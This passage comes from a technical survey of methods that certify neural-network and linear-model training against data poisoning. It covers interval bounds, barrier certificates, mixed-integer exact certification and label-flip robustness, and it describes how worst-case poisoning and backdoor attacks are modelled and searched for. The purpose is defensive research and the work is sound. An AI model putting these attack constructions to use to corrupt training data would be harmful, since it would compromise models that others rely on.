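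Similarly, an attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before training begins, but AGT picks the worst ones again at every step, so it may pick different examples from the same batch on a second pass through the data. The certificates are still sound.

### Why the intervals keep widening

The intervals would grow even if only the first step were poisoned. Suppose the loss for some parameter θ is ½(θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3 and has gradient θ − 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step turns θ into 0.9θ + 0.3. Two training runs that start 1 apart are 0.9 apart after one step and 0.35 apart after ten, so training brings them closer together.

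Interval arithmetic instead widens the interval, because it treats θ and the gradient θ − 3 as if they could vary independently. It computes the new upper bound by subtracting the lowest gradient from the highest θ, and the new lower bound by subtracting the highest gradient from the lowest θ. An interval of width 1 therefore grows to 1.1 after one step and 2.6 after ten.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) derives the general rule for a verifier of the same kind. After each step, half the width of a parameter's interval equals its previous value plus the learning rate times half the width of the gradient interval. The added term can't be negative, so the interval never shrinks. The paper also analyses convergence in a simplified setting where the loss has a single minimum. Training starts to diverge once the parameter interval contains the best value, because the gradient could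 then be positive or negative, which leaves the direction of the update undetermined.

They conclude that certified training should use few steps and a small learning rate. But a small learning rate may not help much if it means taking more steps. In the example above, 20 steps at a rate of 0.05 make about as much progress as ten steps at 0.1, but the interval grows to 2.65 instead of 2.59. Its growth there depends mainly on how much training the network gets in total.

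### Budgets, batches and clipping

AGT's results are easy to misread because its budget n applies to each batch. One experiment uses 2,049,280 readings of household electricity consumption in batches of 10,000, so one pass through the data takes about 205 steps. A budget of 100 allows 100 poisoned readings in every batch, or about 20,500 in total, but the certificate fails if any batch contains more than 100. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every detail of the training process, so the attacker could concentrate the poison in one batch. Without a further assumption about where the poison is, the certificate covers only 100 of the two million readings.

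Larger batches tighten the bounds because each poisoned example has less effect on the mean gradient. If the batch contains ten copies of each of the five gradients above, one replacement can move the mean only to between 0.074 and 0.122, an interval a tenth as wide as before. This works only if the number of poisoned examples stays the same. If the attacker controls 1% of the data, a batch ten times as large will contain about ten times as much poison, and the bound on each step hardly improves, although larger batches still help by reducing the number of steps per pass.

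Clipping limits the influence of inserted examples but also distorts the clean gradients. With κ = 0.2 instead of 1, the five gradients become 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.0. The clean mean drops from 0.10 to 0.08, and the interval narrows from [−0.16, 0.32] to [0, 0.14]. The attacker can no longer reverse the step, but the network learns more slowly from its clean data. An experiment on medical images found the same trade-off between certified accuracy and accuracy without an attack. (The published text has certified accuracy rising as κ increases, but the formula implies that κ must decrease.)

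Adding layers or neurons also loosened the guarantees on the electricity data. A higher learning rate sped up training but made the guarantees loosen faster. Useful certificates therefore often require larger batches and fewer passes through the data than people would normally choose. AGT can analyse an ordinary training procedure without changing it, but it may not prove anything useful about the result.

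### What AGT certified

The experiments ran on a server with two graphics processors:

| Dataset | Training examples | Batch size | Passes | AGT, time per step | Ordinary training, time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 s | 0.12 s |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3 | 1.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 6,000 | 2 | 0.96 s | 0.10 s |
| Driving video | 31,573 | 10,000 | 2 | 53 s | 42 s |

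According to the accompanying analysis, AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. That is true for MNIST and the driving video, but AGT took nearly ten times as long on the retinal scans. Even so, it takes little time compared with retraining on every candidate training set. The electricity run would take less than a minute at the listed speed.

In the MNIST experiment, each batch contained the whole dataset, so the budget had its usual meaning, but the network took only three training steps. A standard compression method first reduced each image to 32 features, which made learning easier. Against flipped labels, AGT certified more predictions than Rosenfeld and colleagues' randomised smoothing when the number of flips was small, and fewer when it was large. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation did at least as well as AGT at every budget, although it had to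 train 3,000 models.

The experiment on retinal scans is closer to a realistic use. The researchers first trained a network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones without showing it any drusen, a type of deposit in the eye. They then retrained only its last part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and might be poisoned. The original network's accuracy is a natural baseline. If the guaranteed accuracy after retraining is higher, using the new data is worthwhile even in the worst case.

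With label errors only, the guarantee stayed above that level until about 600 scans per batch could be mislabelled, which is 20% of the drusen scans. When the attacker could instead change the features by 0.02, the guarantee fell below it at about 500 scans. Backdoor attacks were much harder to rule out. Even with no poisoned training data, allowing the features of the test scans to change by 0.009 reduced the certified accuracy below 50%. The bounds on training can't have caused this, because the parameters are known exactly when there is no poison.

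The driving experiment used PilotNet, which predicts a steering angle from a camera image. The researchers again retrained only the final layers, using a video with difficult lighting and steering angles that might be wrong. Retraining reduced the error on the new video. The guaranteed limit on the error rose with the number of poisoned examples, at a rate that depended strongly on how wrong each angle could be.

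None of these experiments shows how close the bounds are to the damage a real attack could do. On the electricity data, the researchers altered 2,000 readings per batch to push particular parameters as far as possible. The parameters stayed close to their clean values, well inside AGT's intervals. The readings were chosen at random, so a better attack might have moved the parameters further. The gap between AGT's bounds and what an attacker can achieve therefore remains unexplained, as it did for many of the decision-tree predictions.

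### When every example may be slightly wrong

FullCert, the verifier of Lorenz and colleagues, uses the same kind of parameter intervals as AGT but doesn't limit the number of poisoned examples. Its attacker may change every feature of every training example by up to ε, and the test input as well, but not the labels. Because every example may be poisoned, the bounds lose no precision by assuming a different set of poisoned examples for each parameter. The other sources of imprecision remain, and the threat model is so broad that the guarantees hold only for tiny changes.

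FullCert's experiments used an ε of 0.001 for a two-dimensional dataset of half-moons and 0.0001 for MNIST images of ones and sevens. Starting from an untrained network, FullCert certified 75% of the half-moon test points and 60% of the images as correct. Guessing would get about 50% right. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the difference between neighbouring shades in an ordinary greyscale file, so an attacker who had to save the poisoned images in that format could not make a change that small.

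Certified accuracy rose when Lorenz and colleagues first trained the network on 100 clean examples. The closer this pretraining brought the network to its final accuracy, the higher the certified accuracy, but the benefit of the certified training gradually disappeared. AGT's experiments on retinal scans and driving also begin with a network trained on trusted data. In both cases, much of the network's accuracy comes from the clean data, and the verifier only has to bound the effect of a short period of further training.

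FullCert and AGT are fast because they train once, with intervals. FullCert stores each interval as a centre and a radius, and multiplies two matrices of intervals with three ordinary matrix multiplications. Lorenz and colleagues note that FullCert's implementation uses standard software that doesn't round interval bounds outwards, so rounding errors could in principle leave a true value just outside its interval. They expect the effect to be negligible in practice.

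### An optimisation problem at each step

MIBP-Cert, from the same group, tightens the bounds by replacing interval arithmetic within a step with an optimisation problem, in which the forward pass, the gradient and the update are constraints on shared variables. A solver then searches for the smallest and largest values a parameter could have after the step.

Sharing the variables prevents the error in the earlier example with the loss ½(θ − 3)². The solver uses the same θ in both parts of θ − 0.1(θ − 3), so an interval of width 1 shrinks to 0.9, whereas interval arithmetic widens it to 1.1. From the same starting intervals, the bounds from solving such a problem exactly are never looser than those from interval arithmetic, and the advantage accumulates over many steps.

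The disadvantage of MIBP-Cert is the amount of computation it needs. Its problems are "bilinear" because the network multiplies unknown parameters by unknown activations, and "mixed-integer" because each neuron may be on or off. For a network with only 1,000 parameters, finding both ends of every parameter's range would mean solving 2,000 of these NP-hard problems per step, whereas FullCert needs a single pass with interval arithmetic. MIBP-Cert is therefore an option for very small networks, or for those where interval bounds become useless before training ends.

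It also loses some precision between steps. Sosnin and colleagues point out that its analysis is confined to a single training step, so each new step must start from a summary of the previous one. If the summary is a separate range for each parameter, it doesn't record which values can occur together. In the table of two parameters above, the values 0.32 and 0.28 are each possible alone, so even exact ranges would include the impossible case in which both occur. Encoding all the steps in one problem avoids this but makes the problem much larger.

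MIBP-Cert, like FullCert, assumes that the attacker may have changed every example slightly. Sosnin and colleagues have since added mixed-integer bounds to AGT, which also covers attackers who can replace a few examples entirely.

### Learning a barrier from poisoned runs

*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam et al., 2025) argues that interval methods become loose as training progresses and only work for particular networks and training setups. It proposes using barrier certificates, a tool from control engineering for showing that a moving system can never enter a dangerous region. Here the system is the network's parameters, and the dangerous region contains those whose test accuracy is more than a chosen amount below that of a network trained on clean data.

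A barrier is a function B(θ) that meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 for every possible set of initial parameters.
- B is greater than 0 for every unsafe set of parameters.
- If B is at most 0 before a training step, it is still at most 0 afterwards, whatever the attacker has changed within the allowed limit.

If all three conditions hold, training cannot reach the unsafe region, however many steps it takes. The proof doesn't carry bounds from one step to the next, so they don't widen as training continues.

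Finding such a function for a real network is intractable, so Taheri and colleagues learn one from examples. They train thousands of networks on data poisoned with known attacks of different strengths and label the final parameters safe or unsafe. The strongest attack level at which the results remain safe is the "empirical radius". They then train another network to act as the barrier, test it on new poisoned runs, and lower the radius until the barrier passes.

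The fresh runs provide a statistical guarantee. In 1,800 such runs on MNIST, the barrier's conditions never failed. If the true failure rate were more than about 0.5%, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1 in 10,000. Taheri and colleagues can therefore say, with 99.99% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.5%.

The radii they report are far larger than FullCert's:

| Dataset and network | Share of training images poisoned | Accuracy maintained | Empirical radius | Certified radius | Failure rate allowed |
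|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 100% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet | 90% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet | 20% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.5% |

The MNIST radius of 0.13 limits the change to each pixel and is 1,300 times the radius FullCert used for ones and sevens. The other two radii limit the Euclidean length of the change to the whole image. The ResNets have about 11 million parameters. Each run starts from random initial values, so the results, unlike AGT's, aren't tied to one random seed.

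However, these guarantees are much weaker than the certificates discussed so far, which cover every candidate training set. The proof by Taheri and colleagues allows exceptions for a small fraction of the poisoned runs, with each run weighted by how often their sampling would produce it. An attacker doesn't sample at random and would look for those exceptions. The sampled runs also all come from specific attack algorithms, so the 0.5% doesn't apply to a new attack that produces different parameters. Taheri and colleagues describe the method as independent of the attack, but this is true only in the sense that the barrier needs no information about how the attack works. The method therefore isn't sound, and its results are closer to those of a very thorough test.

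The barrier argument also has a gap. A ten-class network with random initial parameters gets about 10% of its answers right. In the proof, these parameters count as safe at the start of training because a clean network at that stage would do no better, but they would be unsafe at the end. Since B depends only on θ and not on the training step, the first condition requires B to be at most 0 at these parameters and the second requires it to be greater than 0. Applying the second condition only to parameters from the end of training avoids most of the conflict in practice, but the three conditions as stated do not include this restriction.

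The listed running time is 53 minutes on a laptop for the MNIST result and about 80 minutes on a server with four high-end graphics processors for each ResNet. The MNIST result required 5,800 poisoned training runs. Fitting them all into 53 minutes would leave about half a second for each, so the listed time probably doesn't include all of the training.

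## Exact certification of a whole training run by mixed-integer programming

AGT and MIBP-Cert lose precision by carrying only parameter bounds from one training step to the next. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues proposed writing the attack, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Solving this problem gives the greatest damage any candidate training set can do and a training set that causes it. The method is sound and complete, but so far it has worked only on very small models.

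### Training as a list of constraints

An optimisation problem has variables, constraints on those variables, and an objective to maximise or minimise. In a mixed-integer quadratically constrained programme (MIQCP), some variables must be whole numbers, and the constraints may multiply two variables together. Modelling poisoning requires whole-number variables, here always 0 or 1, to represent choices such as whether the attacker flips a label. It also requires products of variables, because the model multiplies its parameters by its inputs and the attacker may influence both.

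To describe the attack, the programme gives each training example a switch sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker tampers with that example and 0 otherwise. The switches may add up to at most n. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the altered features x̃ᵢ must satisfy

xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ.

When sᵢ is 0, both bounds equal xᵢ, so the features can't change. A similar constraint lets the label change only when sᵢ is 1. For an attacker who replaces whole examples, the bounds come from a fixed range for each feature, which must be finite.

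The constraints encode each training step by defining the model's score for each example in the batch, then the loss, the gradient and the update. Sosnin and colleagues use the hinge loss for classification. For a label y of +1 or −1, this loss is max(0, 1 − y · score). Its gradient depends on whether the loss is positive or zero, so each example needs another 0/1 variable at each step to record which case applies.

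Suppose a model has a single parameter w = 0.4, the learning rate is 0.1, and the batch contains one example with x = 1.5. The score is 0.6. With the label +1, the loss is 0.4 and the step raises w to 0.55. If the attacker flips the label, the loss is 1.6 and the step lowers w to 0.25. The programme contains both cases, and the switch determines which one applies. The new w is a variable in the constraints for the next step, and the same holds for each step until the end of training.

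Each example keeps the same switch, features and label every time it appears, so the attacker can't choose different poisoned examples for each parameter and step, which AGT allows.

To describe the test, the programme has a variable p for each test input, which is 1 if the model predicts the positive class and 0 if it predicts the negative one. With z as the score, the constraint is

L(1 − p) ≤ z ≤ Up − ϵ(1 − p).

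Here L and U are numbers that no possible score can fall below or exceed, known as big-M constants, and ϵ is a tiny number that settles ties. If p is 1, z must lie between 0 and U. If p is 0, it must lie between L and −ϵ. The objective is the number of test inputs for which p disagrees with the true label. (Two of the published formulas contain slips. The one for the test error counts correct predictions, and the one for the gradient of the hinge loss gives zero for every example in the negative class.)

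Unlike in AGT, a single set of parameters must produce all the errors, so the result covers the whole test set jointly. To get a guarantee for one prediction, a user can use a test set with one input. The attacker can also have a different goal, such as forcing a chosen label or keeping the training loss high so that the model never learns.

These programmes grow quickly. One experiment trains a linear model on 80 examples from Iris, in batches of 20, for four passes. This requires 20 hinge-loss variables at each of 16 steps, or 320 in total. Adding 80 switches, 80 labels and 20 test predictions gives 500 variables that must be 0 or 1. A hidden layer of just ten neurons would add 3,400 more, because each neuron can be on or off for each example at each step and for each test input.

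### Branch and bound on a small tree

Solvers for such problems use branch and bound, which splits the possibilities into groups and discards the groups that can't contain a better solution. Suppose a test set has ten inputs and the attacker can flip two labels. Seven inputs are safe whatever the attacker does. The other three, A, B and C, each depend on one training label. A has a score of 0.8, where a positive score means a correct prediction, and flipping label 1 lowers it to −1.2. Flipping label 2 has the same effect on B, and flipping label 3 has the same effect on C. Two flips can therefore cause at most two errors, but the solver still has to prove this.

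The solver begins with a relaxation, an easier version of the problem that allows labels to be partly flipped. Half a flip lowers a score from 0.8 to −0.2, which is enough to cause an error. The budget of two covers three half flips, so the relaxation gives three errors. Every real attack is also possible in the relaxation, so no real attack can cause more than three errors.

Suppose the solver has also found a real attack, flipping labels 1 and 2, that causes two errors. It now splits the problem by deciding one label at a time:

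| Branch | Most errors in the relaxation | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 3 | Splits on label 1 |
| Label 1 not flipped | 2 | Discards the branch |
| Label 1 flipped | 3 | Splits on label 2 |
| Label 1 flipped, label 2 not flipped | 2 | Discards the branch |
| Labels 1 and 2 flipped | 2 | Discards the branch |

The solver discards a branch when its bound cannot beat the best attack found so far. If the attacker leaves label 1 unchanged, for example, they can cause at most the two errors on B and C, which is no better than the known attack. Once no branches are left, two errors must be the maximum. A single discarded branch can contain a huge number of candidates. In a problem with 100 labels and a budget of five, ruling out all attacks that leave label 1 unchanged would eliminate about 75 million of the 79 million candidates.

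### Why an unfinished search still gives a certificate

Every solution that satisfies all the constraints describes a real attack, since its switches and altered examples specify a candidate training set that anyone can retrain on. No attack can do more damage than the dual bound, which is the highest bound among the branches still open. The true worst case therefore always lies between the best attack found so far and the dual bound.

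If the solver stopped after splitting on label 1, the dual bound would still be three errors, which would prove that the model gets at least seven of the ten test inputs right under any attack within the budget. This certificate is sound but weaker than the exact answer of eight. The known attack shows that no verifier can guarantee more than eight. When the objective is a number of errors, the solver can also round the dual bound down, so a bound of 10.6 errors on 40 test inputs becomes 10 and guarantees an accuracy of 75%.

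Allowing fractional flips does not by itself make the problem easy, because training also multiplies unknown quantities. In the relaxation, the solver replaces each product q = uv by four linear inequalities, known as the McCormick inequalities. If u lies in [a, b] and v in [c, d], they are

q ≥ av + cu − ac, q ≥ bv + du − bd, q ≤ bv + cu − bc, q ≤ av + du − ad.

If both ranges are [0, 2], these inequalities allow q to be anything from 0 to 2 when u = v = 1, although the true product is 1. The solver can improve the relaxation by splitting the range of u into [0, 1] and [1, 2]. The inequalities for each half give exactly 1 at u = v = 1, and the largest error anywhere falls from 1 to 0.5. This is called spatial branching in Gurobi, the commercial solver used in these experiments.

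A solver could split a continuous range forever, so it needs a stopping rule. As Gurobi's *MIP Logging* explains, the solver stops when the relative gap between the best solution and the bound falls below a set tolerance. "Exact" here means exact up to such tolerances.

### Tightening the bounds on the test scores

The relaxation also lets p take values between 0 and 1, so the choice of L and U matters. If a test input from the positive class has a score of 3 in the relaxation, its prediction is correct, but the constraint still lets the solver count up to 1 − 3/U of an error. This is 0.4 with U = 5 and 0.94 with U = 50. For 20 such inputs, the dual bound would be 8 errors with U = 5 and 18 with U = 50, even though all 20 predictions are correct.

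Sosnin and colleagues get their initial constants from interval methods such as AGT, then tighten them by solving two extra optimisation problems. They add one auxiliary input that can take the value of any test input, and find its lowest and highest possible scores. The resulting L and U are valid for the whole test set. Bounding 40 test inputs separately would take 80 extra problems, each about as hard as the original. With only two, the solver can spend longer on each, and it can stop early because the dual bound of an unfinished problem is also a valid limit on the score.

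The disadvantage is that all test inputs share the widest range that any of them needs. Grouping the inputs, for instance by class, gives tighter ranges but requires solving two extra problems per group.

### Separating clean and substituted examples

When the attacker can replace whole examples, the basic formulation has to let each of the 80 training examples lie anywhere in the attacker's range, because any of them might be replaced. This makes the constants for their scores and gradients very loose, even though at least 72 examples stay the same when the budget is 8.

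The remedy is to keep the original examples fixed and add n extra examples that the attacker can choose freely. The programme computes gradients for both, and switches select which original gradients to leave out of each update and which new ones replace them. For a batch of 20 on Iris, the programme computes 28 gradients instead of 20, but only eight have loose bounds.

### Searching for better attacks

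Neither of these aids is designed to find attacks, and a general-purpose solver isn't very good at it because it explores the parameters as free variables, even though the training data determines them. Sosnin and colleagues therefore run a local search alongside the solver. It starts from the best attack found so far, swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones, and retrains many models in parallel on a graphics processor. If one of the new attacks does more damage, the search passes it to the solver. Otherwise, it swaps more examples.

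With 100 labels and five flips, there are 475 ways to swap one poisoned label for an unpoisoned one and 44,650 ways to swap two. The search can test these nearby attacks quickly, but there are nearly 58 million ways to swap all five. If the search tests every combination of flips, it proves which attack is worst without the solver's bound. Sosnin and colleagues say this happens only for very small budgets, such as four or fewer flips.

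In a comparison of the aids on Iris with eight replaced examples, tightening the test scores made the ranges much smaller, and separating the clean and substituted examples reduced them further. Both improved the dual bound faster but had little effect on the best attack found. The local search quickly found strong attacks, which let the solver discard more branches and prove much sooner that the best attack was optimal.

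### What the solver proved

The experiments used Gurobi 13.0 with eight threads and a limit of one hour per problem. Every model was a single linear layer, so the results don't test the formulation on networks with hidden layers.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test inputs | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two species) | 80 | 20 | Replace 8 examples | Worst attack found and proved |
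| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | Change 50 target values by up to 0.5 | Worst attack found and proved |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 40 | Flip up to 20 labels | Worst attack proved only for fewer than 6 flips |

No straight line can separate the two classes in Halfmoons, so the researchers first expanded the two coordinates into nine polynomial features. Flipping a few labels moved the model's decision boundary noticeably. For budgets of six or more flips, the solver ran out of time but still returned an attack and a sound certificate for each budget.

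On Diabetes, the model predicts disease progression, and the attacker tries to keep the average training loss high. The worst attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling, probably because it raised the targets in some batches and lowered them in others, so that successive steps moved the model in opposite directions. The loss also includes the error on the poisoned targets, so part of the increase would occur even if the model hadn't changed.

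In all of these settings, the existing incomplete methods certified a test accuracy of 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, where each poisoned example has more influence than in the experiments those methods were designed for. AGT's per-batch budget also handicaps it. To cover eight replaced examples on Iris, it must allow for eight in every batch of 20, which adds up to 32 in each pass through the data.

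The exact method should never give a worse certificate than the interval methods that supply its constants, even if it stops early, because its first relaxation is at least as tight, but this only helps if the solver can process that relaxation. AGT has certified training on two million electricity readings, while the largest dataset here has 320 examples.

### Brute force as a competitor

Even five flips would have been too many for the enumeration in the nearest-neighbour experiments, which took about a third of a second per candidate. With 100 labels, there are 4,087,976 ways to flip at most four and 79,375,496 ways to flip at most five.

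Training a linear model with nine features is much faster, though. With four passes through the 100 examples, as many as on Iris, one run takes roughly 16,000 arithmetic operations. All 79 million runs would need about 1.3 trillion, which one modern processor core could do in several minutes with efficient code. Six flips give about 1.27 billion candidates, which would take a couple of hours on one core or perhaps 15 minutes on eight. By this rough estimate, plain enumeration could settle a budget that the solver couldn't settle in an hour, so it is worth checking whether brute force is faster before using the exact method for label flips on such a small model.

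The solver's advantage is clearer at larger budgets. With up to 20 flips there are about 7 × 10²⁰ candidates, so enumeration could not finish and would prove nothing. A branch-and-bound search still provides a certificate if it is stopped before it finishes.

The attack on Iris has infinitely many candidates, so enumeration is impossible. For Diabetes, the candidates can be reduced to a finite list, but it is too long to enumerate. The features are fixed and the model is linear with a squared-error loss, so the parameters at every step are a linear function of the targets. The total loss is therefore a convex function of the targets and reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region. This means some worst attack must move each chosen target by the full 0.5, either up or down. With 50 of 320 targets to choose, there are about 10⁷⁴ such attacks. The solver proved which one is worst within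 an hour, which demonstrates its value better than the Halfmoons result does.

### One seed and one order

Like AGT, the method assumes fixed initial parameters and a fixed data order. Certifying ten random seeds would therefore require ten searches, and a certificate does not apply if the trainer reshuffles the data. The method also assumes that a poisoned example takes the same place in the same batch as the original.

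The attacks in these experiments change or replace examples, so the dataset stays the same size. Inserting or deleting an example would normally shift later ones into different batches, which the formulation does not cover. The formulation also takes the learning rate, batch size and number of passes as given. As with a fixed K in nearest neighbours, the certificate does not cover tuning these settings on data that may be poisoned.

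Keeping the seed secret would make many attacks harder in practice, but it would not improve the certified bound, because the certificate already allows for an attacker who knows every detail of training.

Sosnin and colleagues describe their method as the first exact certification of gradient-based training. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* had already certified wide networks against flipped labels, but it used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

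### Replacing the training steps with their end point

No later paper appears to have extended this formulation to larger models. However, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) removes the dependence on a seed for one kind of learner, logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. This learner's training loss has exactly one lowest point, so training that reaches this point gives the same model from any starting values and any order of the data. The programme therefore only has to require that the gradient is zero at the final parameters, rather than describe each training step.

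The attacker in their problem adds a fixed number of examples with preset labels and chooses the features, each between 0 and 1, to make the loss on the clean training data as high as possible. The gradient contains the logistic function σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which is hard for a solver to handle. Costa and colleagues replace its value for each example with a new variable α and use the fact that

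log(1 + e^θ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αθ ≥ 0,

with equality only if α = σ(θ). At θ = 0, for example, the left side is 0 for α = 0.5 and about 0.19 for α = 0.8. Since none of these terms can be negative, requiring their sum over all examples to be at most zero forces every α to its correct value. After some rearrangement, the only products left are those involving the poisoned examples, so the solver doesn't have to branch on anything to do with the clean ones.

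Even so, the problem remains very difficult. Costa and colleagues tested the old and new formulations on eight datasets, with four budgets from 5% to 20% of the training set and two sets of bounds. The solver did not prove an attack optimal within an hour in any of the 128 runs. With the new formulation, the dual bound was between 4.2% and 78.3% above the best attack found. On a breast-cancer dataset with a budget of 5%, the best attack produced a loss of about 45.6, and the solver could only prove that no attack would exceed 73.8. With the old formulation, the solver never improved on a bound that can be calculated from a formula without running the solver. Costa and colleagues note that earlier exact work on a penalised form of linear regression solved only toy examples.

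Here too, the hard part was proving that no worse attack existed. A simple local attack method usually took less than a second and could reduce test accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

Tighter bounds helped less than they did for Sosnin and colleagues. Preprocessing shrank the ranges of the clean examples' scores to 5–38% of their original width but hardly changed the ranges for the poisoned examples. All the remaining products in the new formulation involve poisoned examples, so its dual bounds barely improved.

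The choice of solver may also matter. In preliminary tests, Costa and colleagues got much weaker dual bounds from Gurobi 13.0 than from SCIP, an open-source alternative. Their problems contain logarithms and exponentials, so SCIP may not have the same advantage on the quadratic problems that Sosnin and colleagues solve. Gurobi has since released version 14.0, which it reports solves mixed-integer nonlinear problems more than twice as fast on average. On Halfmoons, though, going from five flips to six multiplies the number of candidates by 16. If solving time grows at a similar rate, a twofold speed-up won't be enough to handle even one more flip.

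## Poisoned labels only: linear classifiers and wide neural networks

In Costa and colleagues' logistic-regression problems, the products that the solver still had to branch on all involved features chosen by the attacker. If the attacker can change only labels, every feature is a known constant and these products disappear. With two classes and m labelled examples, there are also at most 2ᵐ candidate training sets, however large the attacker's budget. Anything the learner computes from features alone, such as the distance between two examples, is the same for every candidate, so the verifier computes it once.

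*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues, 2025) describes a label-only attack in which a loan applicant corrupts labels so that the trained model approves the loan. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* finds that flipping a single label in Karate Club, a small social network, can cut a neural network's accuracy by 50%.

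Label-only threat models differ in the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. The loan applicant wants one particular label for one input, while other attackers want any wrong label, or as many wrong labels as possible across a test set. Gupta and colleagues assume the attacker knows only that the victim will train some linear classifier. The neural network certificates below also cover an attacker who knows the whole training procedure. The budget may be a number of labels or a fraction of them. A 5% budget allows one flip when there are 20 labels and 2,500 when there are 50,000.

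### A robustness number for linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of the total. With two features, it is a straight line with one class on each side. Gupta and colleagues define the robustness r of a training set, for a test input and a label that the attacker wants, as the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier

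- agrees with every label in the changed training set, and
- gives the test input the attacker's label.

The changed labels are the ones this classifier gets wrong on the original data. So r is also the smallest number of training errors made by any linear classifier that gives the attacker's label.

For example, suppose the training set has six white examples at (0, 2), (1, 4), (−2, −1), (−3, −1), (2, −1) and (3, −1), and two black ones at (0, 6) and (1, 7). A horizontal line at height 5 separates the two colors and labels a test input at (0, 0) white, but the attacker wants it labeled black. A horizontal line at height −0.5, with black above it, labels the test input black and misclassifies only (0, 2) and (1, 4), so r is at most 2.

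At least two labels must change. The test input lies inside the triangle formed by (0, 2), (−2, −1) and (2, −1). No line can have all three corners on its white side and a point inside the triangle on its black side, so at least one corner must change its label. The same is true of the triangle formed by (1, 4), (−3, −1) and (3, −1), which shares no corner with the first, so r = 2.

### What the number does and does not guarantee

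The definition requires only that a suitable classifier exist, not that the victim's learner return it, so an attacker who makes r flips may fail. In the example, the line that leaves the widest gap between the classes after both flips is at height 0.5, and it still classifies the test input as white.

Fewer than r flips may also be enough. If the attacker flips only the label of (0, 2), no line fits all eight labels. The lines at heights 5 and −0.5 each make one error, so a learner that minimises errors could choose either. In general, one flip can change the difference between two classifiers' error counts by at most two. If the best linear classifier makes e errors on the clean labels, this learner is guaranteed to keep its prediction only for budgets below (r − e)/2.

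The value of e matters on real data, which a linear classifier can rarely fit perfectly. If the best classifier makes 1,000 errors without any attack, r is at least 1,000, even for a test input whose prediction depends on a single label. A lower bound on r is therefore a sound guarantee about which labellings a linear classifier can fit, but it does not by itself certify a trained model.

### Why it is hard to compute

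Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether r is below a given threshold is NP-complete. They start from the known hard problem of finding a graph's smallest vertex cover. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a vertex cover is a set of nodes that touches every edge. In their construction, each node becomes a training example labelled −1 and each edge an example labelled +1. The attacker has to flip the labels of the examples for the nodes in a vertex cover, which takes two flips for a triangle.

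The printed proof doesn't account for the constant b. With every weight equal to 9 and b = −10, a linear classifier fits all the examples for the triangle and gives the attacker's label without any flips. The result still holds, because adding enough copies of an all-zero example labelled +1 keeps b from being negative.

The difficulty is that the number of ways a linear classifier can divide the points grows very quickly as features are added. With two features, a line can divide 20 points in at most 382 ways, so a verifier could check them all and ignore the other million or so labellings.

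### Lower and upper bounds

Solving a mixed-integer programme with only linear constraints gives the exact value of r. The variables are the weights, b, and a 0/1 variable for each training example that indicates whether its label changes. The programme is practical to solve only for small datasets.

To compute the lower bound, Gupta and colleagues' tool RobustRange randomly splits the training set into parts, solves the programme for each part and adds up the answers. The sum can't exceed r, because the best classifier for the whole dataset makes r errors in total, and each part's minimum is no higher than the number of those errors that fall in it.

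The result depends on how the points are divided. If each part in the example contains one of the two triangles and a black point, both answers are 1 and the lower bound is exact. If one part contains (0, 2), (1, 4) and the two white points on the left, and the other contains the rest, the test input is no longer surrounded in either part, so both answers are 0.

For the upper bound, the tool adds m + 1 copies of the test input, with the attacker's label, to the m training examples and trains an ordinary linear classifier. The copies outnumber the real data, which pushes the classifier towards the attacker's label. If the classifier gives the test input that label, its errors on the original examples form a set of label flips that meets the definition. The tool trains ten such classifiers and keeps the smallest number of flips.

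Selected results from the 15 datasets show how far apart the bounds are:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Attacks that worked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 and 4 | 1,404 | 16 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Essays (BERT features) | 11,678 | 768 | 0.00 | 351 | 22% |
| Loan | 11,200 | 18 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Tweets (word counts) | 18,000 | 300 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 100% |
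| Census Income | 80,136 | 41 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The average lower bound was below 1 for 11 of the 15 datasets. The number of features explains much of this. A linear classifier can normally fit any labels when there are no more examples than features, so a part that small adds nothing to the bound. Dividing the essays into 20 parts, the smallest number Gupta and colleagues mention, leaves about 584 examples in each, fewer than the 768 features. The same reasoning makes it hard to see how Emo, an emotion dataset with as many examples and BERT features as the essays, reached an average lower bound of 560.

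The lower bounds also differ widely between test inputs, which averages don't show. On Census Income, the median lower bound was 0, but the bound exceeded 500 for 5% of inputs. Computing the lower bound took less than four minutes per input on average, and computing the upper bound took less than two.

The last column of the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the researchers flipped the labels used to obtain the upper bound and retrained. The low share for digits is consistent with the example above, where some classifier predicts the attacker's label but the learner returns a different classifier.

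### Wide networks as kernel machines

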